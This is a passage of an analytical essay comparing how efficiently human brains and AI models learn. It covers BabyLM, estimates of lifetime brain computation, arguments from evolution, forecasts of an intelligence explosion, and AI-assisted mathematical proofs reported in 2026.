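The tasks also gave quick and accurate feedback, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the ability to judge whether a proposal is worth pursuing, a part of research that *TasteVal* leaves out. On 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the preferences of experienced researchers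 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

AI also speeds up people who keep control of the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a training program run faster. On this single task, those who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

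### How much of research is trial and error?

Research on learning algorithms looks more like Jacob's tinkering than the afternoon's work of Yudkowsky's programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort the submissions by originality. Of the experts' final submissions, 20% adjusted the settings of a known method, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed the structure of one. None of these, and none of the 540 submissions by models, contained a component new to the literature. The 40-hour limit favors safe choices, so the experiment probably understates how inventive researchers can be. Still, the results fit Hanson's view that most progress comes from many small improvements.

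The history of language models complicates that view, because a few fundamental changes, above all the transformer, account for most of the measured gain. Even such inventions need testing, because nobody can calculate from a new network's description how well it will learn.

One measure of how far research has moved beyond blind search is how well its results can be predicted. Blind variation involves no prediction, and a researcher who could foresee every result would need no experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. On a scale where a typical change between experiments counts as 1, using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61. Random variation between repeated runs makes an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. The best models closed about half the gap between these two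 errors.

The strongest experts also began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Most models didn't do this. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky score for progress. Chance can also spread a harmful mutation despite natural selection, but researchers can repeat a test to check its result.

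## 2023 to 2026: How efficiently brains and AI models learn

The headroom claim is that the brain's learning algorithm falls far short of the best one physically possible. Nobody knows what the best one is, but researchers can compare the brain with algorithms that engineers have built. If one of those learned more than a person from the same experience, that would show the brain has headroom. So far, however, people have learned more than AI models from the same amount of data.

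### A child's words and a model's text

A child who hears 27,000 words a day hears about 100 million in ten years. Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025). Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model divides text. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so Llama 3 trained on about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times what the child heard. People therefore seem to have far higher sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience.

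The ratio exaggerates the difference, because the two learners end up knowing different things. Llama 3 can answer questions about law and chemistry in several languages, which a ten-year-old can't do. The child can also see and touch the things people talk about, and ask questions.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits language models to an amount of text comparable to what a child hears. Entrants train a model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a smaller track (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). Many of the tests are about grammar. A typical item pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and the model passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability.

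After the first contest, the organizers reported that the winning design had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants had tried to imitate childhood by starting with easy text, mostly without success. The best entry in 2024 combined two training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in hidden words. In 2025, the model that ranked first on language tasks among those trained on 10 million words also filled in hidden words, and its training method adjusted which words to hide during training (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 contest. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese alone.

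A network can thus learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Models mostly learn other things from the trillions of words in ordinary training. But entrants' models have some advantages over a child. They get written words instead of a stream of sound, and may go through the text ten times, for a total of a billion words. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first contest was of a kind that children plausibly encounter. That may not matter much, since the paper also cites research in English, French and German in which speech addressed to children did not consistently help models learn grammar.

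*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) cautions that when a model is trained on so little text, its behavior depends mainly on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its design and training method. A good score therefore doesn't show that children learn the same way. This dependence is still encouraging for engineering, because well-chosen assumptions can replace a great deal of data, and entrants found useful ones within a few years.

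### The computation of a lifetime

A learner can also make up for scarce data by using more computation on each example. The BabyLM rules limit training text but not computation, and the organizers found that 2024 entries trained with more computation generally scored higher. Testing whether the brain also benefits from this approach requires an estimate of how much it computes.

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, concluded in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP per second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a person reaches adulthood and some expertise with

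10^15 FLOP per second × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, which gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over the thirty years. Cannell's range in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* is narrower, at 10^23 to 10^25. Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times Carlsmith's central figure, but given his range the ratio could be as low as 5 or as high as 50,000.

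Llama 3 is a closer match. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

| | A person over 30 years | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 × 10^8 words heard | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens |
| Computation | 10^24 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Computation per word or token | 3 × 10^15 FLOP | 4 × 10^11 FLOP |

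Given the uncertainty, the totals are about the same, but the brain does roughly 8,000 times as much computation for each word it hears. Most of this computation goes to seeing, moving and other tasks besides language. Still, extra computation on each experience, rather than a better learning rule, could explain some of the brain's ability to learn from less data. AI developers had little reason to use more computation on each word while they could easily collect more text, but that is changing as they run out of it.

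The comparison would change again if neurons do more than Carlsmith assumed. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised this possibility in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. If the brain performs 10^18 FLOP per second, thirty years would take 10^27 FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4's training. The brain would then use less data than the model but more computation. The brain's lead in sample efficiency is more certain than any comparison of computation, because the amount of data it uses is far better known than the amount of computation.

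### Does evolution count as the brain's pretraining?

Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a new network starts with random numbers. If most of the brain's learning happened during evolution, the comparison with a child's 100 million words understates how efficiently the network learns.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and Tesla, made a version of this argument to Patel in October 2025. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so it cannot have learned this from experience. Karpathy doesn't think engineers can repeat the evolution that produced the zebra. Instead they use pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from the internet. He called it "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model a lot of built-in knowledge before other kinds of learning begin. On this view, a fair comparison would be between a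 training run and a lifetime plus Cotra's total for evolution, and the training run would use far less computation.

Patel objected that DNA is too small to hold a brain's wiring, so evolution seems to have found an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed about the DNA, but replied that a model in pretraining both picks up facts and develops general methods for recognizing and continuing patterns. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep the methods, which he calls the "cognitive core", because he thinks models rely too much on what they remember.

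The sizes involved support Patel's argument as it applies to facts. At about 4 bytes per token, Llama 3's training text takes up 60 terabytes, 80,000 times the 750 megabytes of the human genome. Evolution cannot have given children a substitute for all that reading. But the size of the genome does not limit how much experience it can make unnecessary. A vision network that has to learn separately what a cat looks like in each part of a picture needs examples of cats in every position. Engineers avoid this by making the network use the same detectors everywhere, which takes a few lines of code and greatly reduces the number of examples needed. A genome has room for many such shortcuts.

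Sutskever answers by looking at skills that evolution could not have prepared people for. He accepts that evolution probably helped people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, for example, but can already see extremely well. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have helped in this way, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models need. He takes this as a sign that people may have "better machine learning, period".

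This is good evidence that the brain has more than a set of ready-made skills, though the fields are less new than they look. Mathematics draws on language, spatial reasoning and a sense of quantity, which are much older. People also developed its notation and teaching methods over centuries and kept those that others could learn. Students may learn algebra easily partly because people have shaped it this way. A fairer test would use a subject that nobody had adapted to human minds.

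Sutskever also suggested that evolution may have helped humans learn by giving them emotions. He recalled a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions act as a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. Without such an estimate, a model that learns from rewards may take thousands of steps before it receives a final grade it can learn from. Sutskever thinks models could learn without value functions, but more slowly. If he is right, evolution gave humans something simple and useful that engineers could copy.

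Models' low sample efficiency is mainly a weakness of training, where the lasting changes happen. A model can often pick up a new pattern from two or three examples in a prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 1.1 trillion bits of parameters, or about 0.07 bits for each token of its training text. By Patel's figures, it stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its prompt, 35 million times as much. These numbers measure storage space, not understanding, but they fit the ability to learn quickly from a prompt. Karpathy compared what a model retains from training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory.

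This evidence makes the brain look better than one would expect from the argument that evolution is a weak optimizer. Natural selection, though blind, produced a way of learning from little data that engineers, with all their advantages, had not matched by 2025. That doesn't show that the brain is near the best possible, but it removes an easy reason for thinking that it is far from it.

### Byrnes's missing algorithm

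In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. The whole design must fit in the genome, and it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets without modification. He expects that once researchers find this algorithm, they will be able to train an AI as capable as a person on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022.

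The largest published training run of 2022, for Google's PaLM, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that, 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, is below the low end of Carlsmith's range for a human lifetime. Byrnes describes his figure as a guess based on his views about what neurons compute, and it depends on those views being right.

Byrnes expects progress to be abrupt after that. He thinks getting from the first impressive results to AI far better than people at nearly everything would take at most 30 person-years of research and about two calendar years. Such an AI could have more neurons than a person, run faster, and exist in many copies that share what they learn. Byrnes contrasts this with Yudkowsky's view that AI would improve itself rapidly because human brains are so inefficient. He argues that the decisive change will already have happened by the time an AI can do excellent research. His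 forecast therefore depends on the brain's algorithm being very good, and would hold even if no better algorithm exists.

In the comments, a reader argued against the forecast on the grounds that evolution is blind. It can only add changes that help at once, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers should then get useful results from an incomplete version, and progress should be gradual. Another reader replied that engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place. Yudkowsky's account of how evolution builds interdependent machinery also implies that an incomplete copy of a gradually evolved design may not work, because later changes make earlier parts indispensable.

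Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection. He expects the first brain-like AIs to need perhaps a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and researchers to take a while to close that gap. Developers could also combine the new method with existing language models, which would spread the gains over a longer period. He estimated from AlphaGo Zero and its successor that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. That increase would take two to three and a half years if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, and nothing else improved. Greenblatt still expects a fast transition, of six months to a few years by most measures, so the two men disagree more about how much warning it would give than about its speed.

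### How far beyond the brain?

The headroom claim is that a learner could be better than the human brain, so a brain-like AI would not be enough to prove it. Some headroom must exist, because people with nearly identical genes differ greatly in how fast they learn, which means the average brain cannot be the best possible one. But these differences don't show how much better than the best human a learner could be.

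*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought, models what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. The result depends on how much the takeover speeds up research at first, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how much the software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden gave each quantity a range and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. In about 60% of runs, more than three years' worth of AI progress took place in less than a year, and in about 20%, more than ten years' worth did.

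The brain is a natural marker on the way to the limit of efficiency. Improvements up to its level are known to be possible, because a brain learns with the computation and data of a lifetime. Davidson explained in a comment how he estimated the gains beyond that level. He interviewed people about how efficiency could rise further, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. One reviewer thought there might also be fundamental improvements that nobody had listed, so Davidson made an allowance for these to avoid underestimating the total. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that a critic could fairly ask for a much wider range, which would make very large explosions more likely.

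If a year of AI progress means five times as much training computation and algorithms 2.8 times as efficient, as in recent years, the combined gain is roughly a factor of 14 per year, or about 2,700 over three years and 3 × 10^11 over ten. With chips fixed, better software would have to supply all of that gain. Grok 4's training run used only about 500 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. A software explosion worth ten years of progress would therefore have to produce algorithms hundreds of millions of times as efficient as the brain. Even three years' worth would require algorithms about five times as efficient as the brain, though these multiples would be lower if the initial training run were larger or if the brain computes less than Carlsmith estimated.

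AI could learn more efficiently than the brain even if evolution had found the best learning rule for an animal, because digital copies can pool what they learn and an AI doesn't have to spend computation on digestion or balance. Evolution's weakness as an optimizer matters most when estimating the room for fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm. If evolution optimizes poorly, such improvements are likely and may be large, but this is inferred from how evolution works, and nobody has yet found an algorithm that would confirm it.

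### Surpassing people while learning less from each example

Days after his interview, Sutskever clarified that larger training runs would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Models improved greatly over the following year. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

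On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed, in 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Volunteers checked the proof within a day and certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs verified the proof.

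A system can do this without learning efficiently, because what it knows depends on how much it reads as well as how much it learns from each page. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read Llama 3's training text. A model that learned a thousandth as much from each word as a child does would still learn about 110 times as much in total, minus whatever is lost to repetition.

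Breadth matters in mathematics because a proof may need results from more specialties than any one person has mastered. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that Alpöge's argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and in August 2026, before Alpöge's argument, Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic notes that this result also drew on decades of work by other people.

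A computer can also make far more attempts than a person. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular step each time it tries. If a proof checker can verify the correct answer, 5,000 attempts give a 99.3% chance of success (1 − 0.999^5000). A person whose chance per attempt is 5%, fifty times the model's, has only a 40% chance of success after ten attempts. AlphaGo Zero had a similar advantage because it could play far more games than any person.

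In a reply under *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes finds talk of sample efficiency misleading, because people often do things that nobody has done before, and for those there are no examples to learn from. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was one such thing. It depended on the ability to combine and test ideas, which a model may learn inefficiently and still use well. Byrnes had used the hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution might turn out to be simple once somebody found it. The proof that now exists is not simple, since Alpöge's attempts to write it out in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

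People still contributed a good deal to that result. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. He started in a simpler mathematical setting, then guided the search to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). OpenAI's models needed less help with the 377 results the company released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. That counts against Byrnes's 2025 expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools rather than become researchers.

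Sample efficiency matters more where examples are few and each attempt is slow. A robot can become dexterous through an immense amount of practice in simulation, but in 2025 Sutskever thought robots were still far from learning a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does. AI research falls between robotics and mathematics. An AI can run thousands of small experiments that take hours each, but a full-size training run takes months, and even the richest company can afford only a few.
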